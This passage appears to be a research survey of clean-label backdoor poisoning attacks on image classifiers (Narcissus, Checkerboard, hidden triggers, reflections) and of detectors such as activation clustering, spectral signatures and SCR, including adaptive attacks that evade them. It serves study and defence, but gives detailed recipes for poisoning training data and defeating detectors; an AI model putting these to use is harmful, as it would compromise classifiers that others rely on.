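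Turner and colleagues stamped the BadNets patch on 1,250 images, 25% of one CIFAR-10 class, and kept the correct labels. The attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. With false labels, about 75 images were enough. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) compared false and correct labels using 25 poisoned images. The patch had a success rate of 88.12% with false labels and 2.60% with correct ones. The rates for a blended trigger were 77.99% and 1.40%.

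These simple triggers do work when enough of the target class is poisoned. When Zeng and colleagues poisoned 70% of it, the triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time, but accuracy on clean images of that class fell from 94% to about 85%. No other class had accuracy below 89%, so a user who checked each class separately would have noticed the drop. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the entire class, their network misclassified all images of that class without the trigger, because it had learned to rely only on the trigger.

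### A faint wave over a fifth of the class

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, put the aim precisely: the network should treat the trigger as sufficient for the target class but not as necessary. They accepted that this takes many poisoned images and looked for a pattern that is faint to people but easy for a network to pick up. For traffic signs they added a horizontal wave of brightness,

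$$v(i,j)=\Delta\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi jf}{m}\right),$$

where $j$ is the pixel's column, $m$ the number of columns, $f$ the number of waves across the image and $\Delta$ their strength. MNIST digits have a nearly uniform dark background, so there a simple ramp, $v(i,j)=j\Delta/m$, was enough. It makes the picture slightly brighter from left to right.

As with the blended trigger, the attacker can strengthen the signal at test time. The ramp had a strength of 30 out of 255 during training in all of these MNIST tests:

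| Target digit | 20% of the class poisoned, test strength 30 | 40% poisoned, test strength 30 | 40% poisoned, test strength 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 85% | 97% |
| 4 | 23% | 69% | 92% |
| 7 | 28% | 70% | 90% |
| 9 | 67% | 91% | 99% |

Below 20% the success rate dropped quickly. Barni and colleagues put the price of correct labels at about ten times as many poisoned images.

The wave was less effective on 16 classes of German traffic signs. With 20% of the target class poisoned, the success rate ranged from 26% to 73% across target signs when the wave was weakest at test time, and from 78% to 93% when it was strongest. These figures overstate the attack's overall success because they average only the seven source classes on which it worked best.

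### Making the real object harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues targeted the cause. If $p_t$ is already high without the trigger, the attacker can lower it by degrading the object slightly, but not so much that the label looks wrong.

Their first method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image. The attacker finds the lists $z_1$ and $z_2$ that best reproduce a target-class image and an image from another class, moves part of the way from one to the other, and generates a new image:

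$$x=G\big((1-\tau)z_1+\tau z_2\big).$$

(The paper's formula swaps the two weights, but its pictures match this version.) At $\tau=0.2$, the image is a fifth of the way from a frog to a horse and still looks like a frog. The attacker then adds the trigger and keeps the label "frog".

The second method borrows from adversarial examples. The attacker takes a separately trained classifier and searches near the original image for the version that this classifier finds hardest to label correctly:

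$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}L(x',y,\theta).$$

Turner and colleagues settled on $\varepsilon=300$, measured in Euclidean distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change of this size, spread evenly, would move each value by about 5 levels out of 255.

With the second method, 75 poisoned images (1.5% of the class) gave success rates above 50% for half of the ten target classes. The GAN method was less effective, possibly because its images are blurry. A network trained on images with few clear features can learn a weak association with the trigger, which the clear features of a real test image then outweigh. Adversarial changes add features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn an association strong enough to outweigh them during training. The results of adding random noise to the poisoned images are consistent with this explanation, since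 a little noise usually helped the attack and a lot made it fail.

Turner and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly by tracking the loss on the poisoned images during training. With the trigger in place, the loss was as low as on clean images or lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout, so the network had not learned to recognise the objects in them.

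Ordinary training also crops and flips images at random, which made a patch in one corner almost useless. Copying the patch to all four corners fixed this, and the random crops and flips then made the attack stronger. In the final version, the patch altered pixels by only 16 levels in the training images and appeared at full strength at test time. The attack needed about 300 poisoned images, 6% of the class. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the victim's architecture and had data from every class, but a weaker attacker with a different architecture and dataset still had some success.

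### Keeping the trigger out of the training set

In all of these attacks the trigger is somewhere in the training data. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed it. They start with an image $t$ from the target class and an image $\tilde s$ from another class, the source class, with a patch pasted on. They then look for a poisoned image $z$ that looks like the first but has the features of the second:

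$$\arg\min_z\lVert f(z)-f(\tilde s)\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert z-t\rVert_\infty<\epsilon,$$

where $f$ gives the features from a late layer of a network and $\epsilon$ is 16 out of 255. To cover new images and patch positions, the procedure keeps drawing fresh patched images, pairs each with the nearest poisoned image in feature space, and moves every pair closer together.

The victim downloads the same network, freezes it and trains only a new last layer. That layer has to put the poisoned images on the target side of its boundary. Patched source images lie in the same region of feature space, so many of them fall on that side too, even though no training image contained the patch.

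Saha and colleagues tested this on pairs of ImageNet classes, with 100 poisoned images beside 800 clean ones in the target class. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture and could appear anywhere. Accuracy on patched source images fell from 98.7% without poisoning to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images was 98.2%. BadNets, which uses a visible patch and false labels, lowered accuracy on patched source images to 42.4% under the same conditions, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective in these tests.

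The attack depends on the frozen network, though. When the attacker matched features from an earlier layer and the victim retrained three layers instead of one, accuracy on patched images rose from 50.4% to 64.6%. The attack is also less effective with many source classes at once. In a task with 20 classes, where chance would give 5%, it caused 69.3% of patched images from one chosen source class to be classified as the target class, but only 30.7% when the images came from any class.

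Saha and colleagues took the feature-matching idea from clean-label targeted poisoning, which uses no trigger and affects only test images chosen in advance. In the version they built on, the poisoned images resemble one chosen test image in feature space. They turned this into a backdoor attack by replacing that image with a set of images that carry the trigger patch. *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (ECCV 2020) presents another clean-label targeted poisoning attack.

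### Reflections in glass

Another way to hide a trigger is to make it look like something that belongs in photographs. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, an ECCV paper, used the reflections that appear when somebody takes a picture through a window. Their attack, Refool, models such a picture as

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+x_R\otimes k,$$

where $x$ is the scene behind the glass, $x_R$ is the reflected scene, and convolution with the kernel $k$ describes what the glass and camera do to the reflection. The physics gives three cases:

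| Situation | Effect of the kernel | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| Scene and reflection are both in focus | Makes the reflection fainter | Strength 0.05 to 0.4 |
| The reflection is out of focus | Blurs it with a Gaussian kernel | Blur width 1 to 5 |
| The glass is thick, so light reflects more than once | Produces two shifted copies, a "ghost" | Strength 0.15 to 0.35, shift 3 to 8 |

The attacker uses a set of reflections rather than a single fixed one, and chooses them by trial and error from a public photo collection. In each round, the attacker adds 200 candidate reflections to training images, trains a model, and scores each reflection by how many validation images it causes the model to assign to the target class. The 200 highest-scoring candidates go into the next round. Untried candidates receive the median score, so they can still be selected later. The attacker can run these rounds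 on a different dataset from the one under attack. After the final round, the attacker adds reflections only to images of the target class.

Liu and colleagues report success rates of at least 75.16% on five datasets, with less than 3.27% of the training data poisoned and almost no loss of clean accuracy. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they did not need to degrade the original objects in the poisoned images. The poisoning rate is higher when measured as a share of the target class.

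### Narcissus: a trigger that resembles the target class

A square, a wave or a reflection has nothing to do with birds, and Zeng and colleagues think this is why the earlier attacks need so many images. In Narcissus, which appeared at the security conference CCS in 2023, the attacker computes a pattern that a network already takes as a sign of the target class:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\sum_{x\in D_t}L\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\,t\big).$$

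Here $D_t$ is a set of target-class images and $f_{\text{sur}}$ is a surrogate model that the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim's. The pattern makes the surrogate classify bird images as birds more confidently. It moves images towards the middle of the class rather than across a boundary with another class, so the attacker needs no images from the victim's other classes.

For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues first trained the surrogate on Tiny ImageNet, which shares no classes with it, and then briefly on CIFAR-10's bird images. They optimised the pattern for 1,000 steps, changing no pixel value by more than 16 levels, and added it to a few randomly chosen bird images. At test time they multiplied the pattern by three, so it could change pixel values by up to 48 levels.

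With 25 poisoned images, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 97.36%. It was 85.81% on Tiny ImageNet with 50 poisoned images, and 99.89% on a dataset of 83 celebrities' faces with three of the 12,454 images poisoned. Clean accuracy barely changed. The label-consistent attack reached 3.21% on CIFAR-10, also with 25 poisoned images, which is expected because its final version needed around 300.

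The attacker still has to know the victim's general task and have examples of the target class. That is realistic for someone who submits their own face to a recognition system without knowing who else is in it. The attack depends less on the victim's architecture, with success rates between 82.05% and 100% across nine pairings of surrogate and victim models.

A pattern like this is close to a universal adversarial perturbation, which would work without any poisoning. Zeng and colleagues report a success rate of 0.44% for an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model, which suggests that the 25 poisoned images contribute to the attack's success.

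### Checkerboard: a trigger from a formula

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, dropped the surrogate altogether. They looked for a fixed pattern that stands out as much as possible from the way natural images vary. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of clean images, which records how their pixel values vary together, then adding $\alpha\delta$ to every image separates the altered images from the originals by

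$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

This is large when the pattern changes pixels in a way that natural images rarely do. Estimating $\Sigma$ takes data, so Yang and colleagues replaced it with a general fact about photographs: neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. With the same change $g$ in all three colour channels, the problem becomes

$$\max_{-1\le g_i\le1}\;\lambda\!\!\sum_{\text{neighbours }i,j}\!\!(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2,\qquad\lambda,\beta>0.$$

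No squared difference can exceed 4, and no $g_i^2$ can exceed 1. The checkerboard $g_{u,v}=(-1)^{u+v}$ reaches both limits everywhere because horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels always have opposite signs, and only its negative does equally well. The attacker can therefore write down the trigger without any training or search.

The proof covers only the separation between sets of images, so experiments were needed to show whether a network would learn the pattern. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a change of 10 levels, the checkerboard had a success rate of 95.72%, compared with 0.64% for random noise of the same strength. Vertical stripes reached 84.01% and horizontal stripes 58.44%. The formula scores the two equally on a square image, so it is at best a rough guide to what a network learns. A brightness pattern computed from all 50,000 training images reached 93.48%, no better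 than the checkerboard. Unpoisoned models responded to the checkerboard at most 5.20% of the time.

Even a single poisoned image gave a success rate of 74.41%. The attack was less effective on two transformers, a newer type of network, with success rates of 50.23% and 35.77% using 20 images. Strong blurring also reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero, because it averages out a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. Using larger squares and 100 poisoned images raised the rate back to between 51% and 71%.

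The two attacks compare as follows on CIFAR-10:

| | Narcissus | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs to design the trigger | Target-class examples, related public images, a surrogate | Knowledge that the task uses natural images |
| Time to prepare the poison, measured by Yang and colleagues | Roughly 1,000 to 100,000 seconds, the range for attacks that use optimisation | Under 0.1 seconds |
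| Poisoned images | 25 | 20 |
| Largest pixel change in training / at test time | 16 / 48 levels | 10 / 10 levels |
| Success rate in its inventors' tests | 97.36% | 95.72% |
| Success rate in Yang and colleagues' test with equal limits | 0.53% | 95.72% |

Both attackers also need some target-class images to poison. Checkerboard's construction clearly requires fewer resources and less knowledge, but whether it succeeds more often is less certain. The 0.53% for Narcissus comes from a test with 20 images, a weaker pattern and no magnification, so it doesn't contradict the original result. A second test is harder to explain. Yang and colleagues gave each attack its published settings and 500 poisoned images, and Narcissus reached only 50.1%, about half of what its inventors report with 25 images. The default target class was "airplane" instead of "bird", which may account for some of the gap.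 Barni and colleagues' older sinusoidal wave reached 92.5% in the same test. These figures come from the inventors of a competing attack, and they mainly show how much a success rate depends on who sets up the experiment.

### The class-size limit

Because a clean-label attack is confined to the target class, the size of that class caps the poisoning rate. If the class has $N_t$ of the $N$ training images and the attacker alters a share $s$ of it, the rate is

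$$\rho=s\,\frac{N_t}{N}\le\frac{N_t}{N}.$$

With $K$ classes of equal size, the poisoning rate can be at most $1/K$, which is 10% for CIFAR-10, 1% for CIFAR-100, and about 0.1% for ImageNet. Reaching the limit on CIFAR-100 means poisoning all 500 training images in the target class. The 10% rate common in dirty-label experiments is therefore impossible on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

For Narcissus and Checkerboard, the two shares compare as follows:

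| Attack and dataset | Poisoned images | Share of the dataset | Share of the target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 97.36% |
| Narcissus, Tiny ImageNet | 50 | 0.05% | 10% | 85.81% |
| Checkerboard, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.72% |
| Checkerboard, CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 96.39% |
| Checkerboard, 100 ImageNet classes | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83.76% |

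The two Narcissus rows have the same poisoning rate, but the attacker needs one image in 200 of the class in the first and one in ten in the second. In the last row, the attacker has to control two out of every five pictures in the class, and even a small reduction, from 520 images to 460, lowered the success rate to 59.23%. Someone who supplies all the photographs of their own face could easily control that share, but it would be much harder for a class of pictures collected from many independent websites.

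## Detection experiments on training images

A defender with access to the training set has all the poisoned images, but they are mixed with clean images that carry the same label. Separating them is hard because the defender doesn't know the trigger, the target class or whether an attack took place. Most detectors start by training a network on the suspect data, even though it may learn a backdoor, because its features can reveal differences between poisoned and clean images that are hard to find in the pixels. The defender then deletes the flagged images and trains a new network on the rest.

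### Activation clustering

A backdoored network may classify both a genuine speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as speed-limit signs, but it uses the content of the genuine sign in the first case and the stop sign's features combined with the sticker in the second. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) looked for this difference in the network's last hidden layer. They took that layer's output for every training image in a class, compressed it to ten numbers, and split the images into two groups with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each image to the nearer one. The method needs no images known to be clean.

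K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried three tests. The first trains a new network without the suspect group and then classifies that group with it. The network should mostly give clean images the label they have in the training set, and mislabelled images the label of the class they came from. The score is the number of images that keep their training label divided by the number assigned to the most common other class, and a score below 1 indicates poison. The second test compares the sizes of the two groups, since a clean class tends to split roughly in half. The third uses the silhouette score, which is higher when the groups are compact and far apart.

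The tests used seven classes built from MNIST digits and two classes of US traffic signs. Poisoned images made up 15% of the poisoned version of each class, except for one traffic-sign class, where they made up 30%.

| Test | Poisoned classes | The same classes without poison |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 23.7 |
| Share of images in the smaller group | 15% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
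| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.08 to 0.11 |

The two columns differ widely only on the reclassification test. The silhouette scores overlap, and the warning-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

With 10% poison on MNIST, the clustering sorted 99.97% of images correctly, compared with 58.6% when Chen, Carvalho and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on the traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison. But these are large shares, and the researchers could not plant the traffic-sign backdoor with 10% or less.

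Activation clustering does worse when few images are poisoned. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, point out that k-means works poorly when groups differ greatly in size. Their detector finds dense regions in the feature space without fixing the number of regions in advance. For each region, it subtracts the centre of some trusted images of the same class from the region's centre, then adds the difference to the features of clean images from other classes. If many of these images are then misclassified, the region probably contains the trigger's features. Unlike activation clustering, this requires a few clean images per class.

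The reclassification test will probably miss clean-label attacks, because a network trained without the suspect images is still likely to give them the labels they already have.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, presented at NeurIPS, score each image separately instead of dividing a class into groups. Let $R(x_i)$ be the features of image $x_i$, $\bar R$ the average over all images with the same label, and $v$ the direction in which the features of that class vary most. The score is

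$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The idea is that a group of poisoned images stretches the class in one direction, so $v$ points roughly from the clean images to the poisoned ones. Suppose a class has 5,000 clean images at 0 along $v$ and 500 poisoned images at 11. The average is then 1, so each clean image scores $(0-1)^2=1$ and each poisoned image scores $(11-1)^2=100$. The smaller group scores higher because the average lies closer to the larger one. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, the average would be 5.5 and every image would score the same.

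Real features are more spread out, and Tran and colleagues worked out how large the gap has to be. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of poison in the class, $\Delta$ the difference between the average features of the two groups, and $\sigma^2$ the largest variance of either group in any direction, a sufficient condition is

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

A suitable threshold on the score then misclassifies less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group. The poison fraction appears in the denominator because the poison adds only $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the variance along $\Delta$, which must exceed the natural variation of the class. The condition requires a gap of at least about 8 times $\sigma$ with 500 poisoned images among 5,500, and about 24 times $\sigma$ with 1% poison. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still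 work with a smaller gap.

The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and removes 1.5 times as many, starting with the highest scores. If the limit is 500, the method discards 750 images, at least 250 of which are clean. The defender does not know the target class, so the same rule applies to every class. Across the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the method discards 7,500 images, and if only one class contains poison, at least 7,000 of them are clean.

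Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, using single pixels and small X and L shapes as triggers. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to the target class. In the main results for 500 images, the removal step left between 0 and 7 of them. With 250, it usually left 10 or fewer, but in one case it left 57. The backdoor in that case was already weak, with an attack success rate of 74.2%, and retraining reduced the rate to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. The method still worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class, which makes the clean images more varied, but it did not work when applied to raw pixels.

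These tests all used small triggers and false labels. Saha and colleagues ran the method on their hidden-trigger attack, which keeps the correct labels. They told the detector which class was poisoned and let it flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and at best it found about half. They attribute this to the weak separation between poisoned and clean images.

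### Latent separability and its failure

Both methods depend on latent separability, which means that poisoned and clean images in the target class form distinct groups in feature space. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks (2023)* argues that every detector has to make some assumption of this kind, because the data alone don't determine which images are poisoned. In practice, the methods' reliability depends on how easily an attacker can violate the assumption.

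The groups have two common explanations. Since the trigger has to override the image's real content, the network may learn a very strong signal for it, which dominates the features. Or the network may learn the backdoor as a separate shortcut that does not depend on the image's content, so the two kinds of image need not have similar features. Neither explanation guarantees separation, and Guo and colleagues noted in their earlier overview that separation is weak for a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10.

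Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (ICLR 2023) that a poison-only attack can greatly reduce the separation. They built two adaptive attacks, one with a blended trigger and one with patches, and compared them with six earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 poisoned images with the target label, not counting any supporting images. They tested activation clustering, spectral signatures and two newer detectors, SCAn and SPECTRE. SCAn separates the part of an image's features that identifies its class from the part that varies within the class. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by first estimating the normal variation of the clean images and correcting for it.

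| Detector | Poison removed, six earlier attacks | Poison removed, adaptive blended attack | Poison removed, adaptive patch attack | Success after retraining, blended / patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 76.5% / 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% to 98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 62.0% / 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% | 76.0% / 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.2% / 97.5% |
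| SPECTRE | 96.4% to 100% | 6.9% | 0% | 69.0% / 94.8% |

SPECTRE's results show most clearly what an attacker gains by knowing the defence. SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison from the six earlier attacks while discarding only 0.2% of the clean images, but it was almost useless against the adaptive attacks. The silhouette score of the target class was also lower for the adaptive attacks, at 0.11 and 0.09, compared with 0.26 or more for the earlier ones.

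The second column also shows that the two methods from 2018 were unreliable even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Activation clustering removed all the BadNets poison but none from the blended attack or ISSBA. The 150 poisoned images make up about 3% of the target class, and k-means handles that kind of imbalance badly. When Qi and colleagues ran spectral signatures on a dataset with no poison, the method discarded 7,500 of the 50,000 images (15%), exactly the number its removal rule produces with a limit of 500 per class.

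When Qi and colleagues increased the number of poisoned images to 1,000, their attacks became much easier to detect because the network learned a strong signal for the trigger. Even with 150 poisoned images, a boundary fitted using knowledge of which images were poisoned still revealed some separation. The experiments show that latent separability can fail badly enough to defeat four detectors, but they leave open whether a poison-only attack can remove it altogether.

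### Looking at frequencies instead of features

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, the ICCV 2021 paper by Zeng, Park, Mao and Jia, presents a detector that avoids this problem by using only the image's frequency spectrum, not the suspect network. Colours in photographs mostly change gradually between neighbouring pixels, so low frequencies dominate, and the strength of higher frequencies falls roughly with the square of the frequency. A trigger can disturb this pattern in several ways.

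A patch adds high-frequency content to an image because it has sharp edges. The discrete cosine transform is linear, so the spectrum of the altered image is the sum of the original image's spectrum and the spectrum of the change. Even a change to a single pixel is spread across low and high frequencies. It stands out at high frequencies because photographs have little strength there. A blended picture has no hard border, but mixing two unrelated images makes neighbouring pixels differ more than they would in either one. Triggers made by generative networks contain regular high-frequency traces because these networks enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full image.

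A defender can train the detector without examples of real triggers. Zeng, Park and colleagues took clean images and made a damaged copy of each, using one of five kinds of change: a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow, or a faint overlay of another image. They trained a small network to tell the frequency spectra of the clean images from those of the damaged ones. For CIFAR-10 this gave 100,000 training examples. The test images contained triggers from published attacks that were not used in training, and the detector caught 98.5% of these images on average across three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it caught 90.5% of the BadNets images, while a detector trained on pixels caught 1.38%.

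The paper reports overall accuracy instead of a false positive rate, but the test sets were half clean and half triggered, so the missing number follows from the other two:

$$\text{FPR}=1+\text{detection rate}-2\times\text{accuracy}.$$

For the BadNets patch, this gives:

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Triggered images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 2% |
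| GTSRB | GTSRB | 92.6% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 99.6% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, then adjusted with 100 clean GTSRB images | GTSRB | 96.0% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Chinese traffic signs | 98.0% | 76% |

Zeng, Park and colleagues conclude that a defender without the original data can train the detector on a public dataset. The false positive rates in the last column make this much less attractive. Without adjustment, the transferred detector flags most clean traffic signs, so its high detection rate means little. Adjustment helps, but on GTSRB it also lowered the detection rate for blended triggers from 96.2% to 45.7%. Even at the 2% false positive rate in the first row, a defender would discard more than 1,100 clean CIFAR-10 images to catch about 450 of 500 poisoned ones.

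The inventors also looked for a trigger that their detector would miss. Blurring existing triggers removed the high frequencies, but the resulting backdoors succeeded only 75.5% of the time on average and noticeably lowered clean accuracy. They therefore used optimisation to find a smooth pattern that a network could still learn easily. At a poisoning rate of 10%, this trigger succeeded 97.25% of the time, and clean accuracy was 84.5%, about one percentage point below that of a network trained on clean data.

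Training the detector further on one blurred trigger enabled it to recognise that trigger but not the smooth one or other blurred ones. After further training on the smooth trigger instead, it correctly classified 82.5% of a mixed set of clean and smooth-trigger images and caught an average of 89.4% of images with blurred triggers it had not been trained on. Filtering the training set with this detector reduced the smooth trigger's success rate to 18%. The experiment suggests that the range of triggers a frequency detector can recognise is limited by the changes it was trained on. The frequency-based FTrojan attack exploited the same weakness a few months later.

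### Finding images to trust

The frequency detector learns from clean images, which a defender with an untrusted dataset may not have. Meta-Sift, a method from 2023, therefore searches the dataset for a subset that is almost certainly clean, rather than for poisoned images. It uses the prediction loss, because a network trained on clean images tends to predict the labels of poisoned ones badly.

According to Han and colleagues, the Meta-Sift researchers tested five defences that rely on trusted images by adding poisoned images to the trusted set. All five broke down when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made the frequency detector worse than random guessing. The researchers also tested five automatic criteria for picking clean images on CIFAR-10. None was precise enough, and several did worse than picking at random against at least one attack.

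Detection and false positive rates are not a natural way to score Meta-Sift, because it does not have to classify every image. It can ignore thousands of clean images at no cost, as long as the few hundred it selects contain no poison. Meta-Sift also needs no trusted images at the start, which makes it a possible first step for other detectors. (Its results on ImageNet belong with the independent re-tests.)

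### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Three recent detectors assume that the defender already has a small clean set, and each uses a different signal.

PSBD (CVPR 2025) uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. If dropout changes the prediction for an image, the network was probably relying on many features of the image's content. An unchanged prediction is more suspicious, because a strong trigger signal can survive the loss of many other features.

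In the second method, published at ICLR in 2026, the defender uses sharpness-aware minimisation to train the network that examines the data. This technique looks for weights at which the loss stays low even when the weights change slightly. The researchers found that it strengthens the activations linked to a backdoor, which makes poisoned images easier for existing detectors to spot. One such detector, Beatrix, uses clean images to learn which features normally occur together in each class and flags images that deviate.

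Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, start from the observation that clean images of one class can differ a great deal, which hides the poison. For each training image with features $h_i$, their detector finds the mixture of clean images of the same class that resembles it most, and keeps only what is left over:

$$r_i=h_i-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}h^{\text{clean}}_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge0,\quad\sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1.$$

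The detector looks for a shift $u_c$ that many images of class $c$ share, because a large remainder $r_i$ may just mean that the image is unusual. It selects the classes whose shifts are far larger than the others and scores each image in them by the projection of its remainder onto the shift, $s_i=u_c^{\top}r_i/\lVert u_c\rVert$. The clean images determine the threshold.

Yang and colleagues compared all three against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Every method in the table had 30 clean images per class. The first number is the average detection rate and the second is the average false positive rate.

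| Detector | Signal | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | Predictions that dropout does not change | 74.07% / 19.94% | 54.76% / 2.46% | 53.02% / 4.08% |
| Sharpness-aware training with Beatrix | Unusual combinations of features | 83.17% / 5.01% | 68.82% / 5.05% | 77.82% / 5.04% |
| SCR | Shared deviation from clean images | 99.71% / 1.96% | 99.87% / 0.43% | 99.81% / 0.23% |

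The averages combine very different results for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, PSBD caught at least 90% of the poisoned images in all eight dirty-label attacks, but less than 15% in three of the four clean-label ones. Sharpness-aware training helped mainly on the larger datasets. Without it, Beatrix detected 37.40% on CIFAR-100 and 53.73% on Tiny ImageNet, but 81.17% on CIFAR-10, which left less room for improvement. None of the eight older or rival detectors compared reached 80% against every attack on even one dataset.

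SCR's lead is large, but its inventors ran the comparison and chose the settings, including those of the rival methods. They also left out attack configurations with a success rate of 80% or less and used only attacks with a single target class, which the step that singles out classes depends on. Their test against Qi and colleagues' adaptive blended attack was easier than the original, with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (1%) instead of 150. SCR caught 98.6% of the poisoned images. SPECTRE caught 83.4%, up from 6.9% in the original test. It was told the target class and the number of poisoned images, but the larger amount of poison probably helped as well. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how SCR would do against the attack at its stealthiest.

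The overall false positive rate can also understate the share of clean images lost from a class, because SCR removes images only from the classes it singles out. In one test, the clean-label attack BAAT poisoned 500 of the 5,000 images in one CIFAR-10 class, and SCR wrongly flagged 2.44% of all clean images, or about 1,200. In the example that Yang and colleagues show for this attack, SCR singled out only the target class. All the false positives would then come from that class's 4,500 clean images, and SCR would have removed more than a quarter of them, although the threshold is meant to flag about 1%.

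The effect on the finished classifier was nevertheless small. After retraining on the filtered CIFAR-10 data, the attack success rate averaged 0.54%. Accuracy on the target class was 92.95%, about the same as with the original clean dataset (92.80%) but below the 95.26% that Yang and colleagues reached by removing only the poison. When they ran SCR on datasets without poison, it singled out no class and removed nothing, a clear improvement over spectral signatures. This result depends on the step that singles out classes, since without it SCR flagged 47% to 63% of clean images.

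The need for clean images is the main practical drawback. Thirty per class comes to 300 for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, and someone has to check that none are poisoned. Detection got worse with fewer clean images. *RPP (2026)* addresses another difference between these benchmarks and ordinary data, where some classes have far more images than others, and aims for a certified guarantee.

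Han and colleagues try to reduce the cost by using poisoned images as well. An expert who inspects data closely enough to confirm that some images are clean will sometimes find poison too, and most defences throw that information away. Their detector, SAGE, computes features with a network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, and compares each suspect image $x$ with every verified image $x_j$:

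$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(x,x_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(x,x_j)}}.$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, "sim" measures the similarity of two images' features, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches count. For example, with $\tau=10$, one verified poison at similarity 0.9 and one verified clean image at 0.6, the score is 0.95. With ten clean images at 0.6, it drops to 0.67. SAGE fits no parameters to the verified images, so a small set cannot cause overfitting.

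On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the data, but this result is for targeted poisoning without a trigger. Han and colleagues report that SAGE was the only method to suppress four clean-label backdoor attacks, including Narcissus, without discarding too much of the training set. One rival reached a significantly lower attack success rate, but it removed so much data that the classifier's accuracy fell below 50%. Han and colleagues also found that spreading the verified clean images evenly over the classes mattered more than having many of them. SAGE needs a few poisoned images that have already been identified, so it suits a defender cleaning up after a known attack better than one who only suspects an attack.

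## Detection experiments on finished models

Someone who downloads a finished classifier often has a few correctly labelled test images but none of the training data. Checking the classifier's accuracy on those images cannot reveal a backdoor. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) give the examples of an operator of infrastructure that relies on an old classifier and an owner of a phone app that contains a classifier. They assume that such users have too few clean images to train a replacement. A detector therefore has to find the backdoor in the model's behaviour or weights.

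### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, presented a trigger inversion method at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. (They are not the Wang and Yao who devised FTrojan.) They treat a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. Making a clean model classify cats, ships and trucks all as airplanes takes a large change to the pictures. In a backdoored model the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works can't be larger than the trigger:

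$$\delta_{\text{all}\to t}\;\le\;|T_t|\;\ll\;\min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\text{all}\to i}.$$

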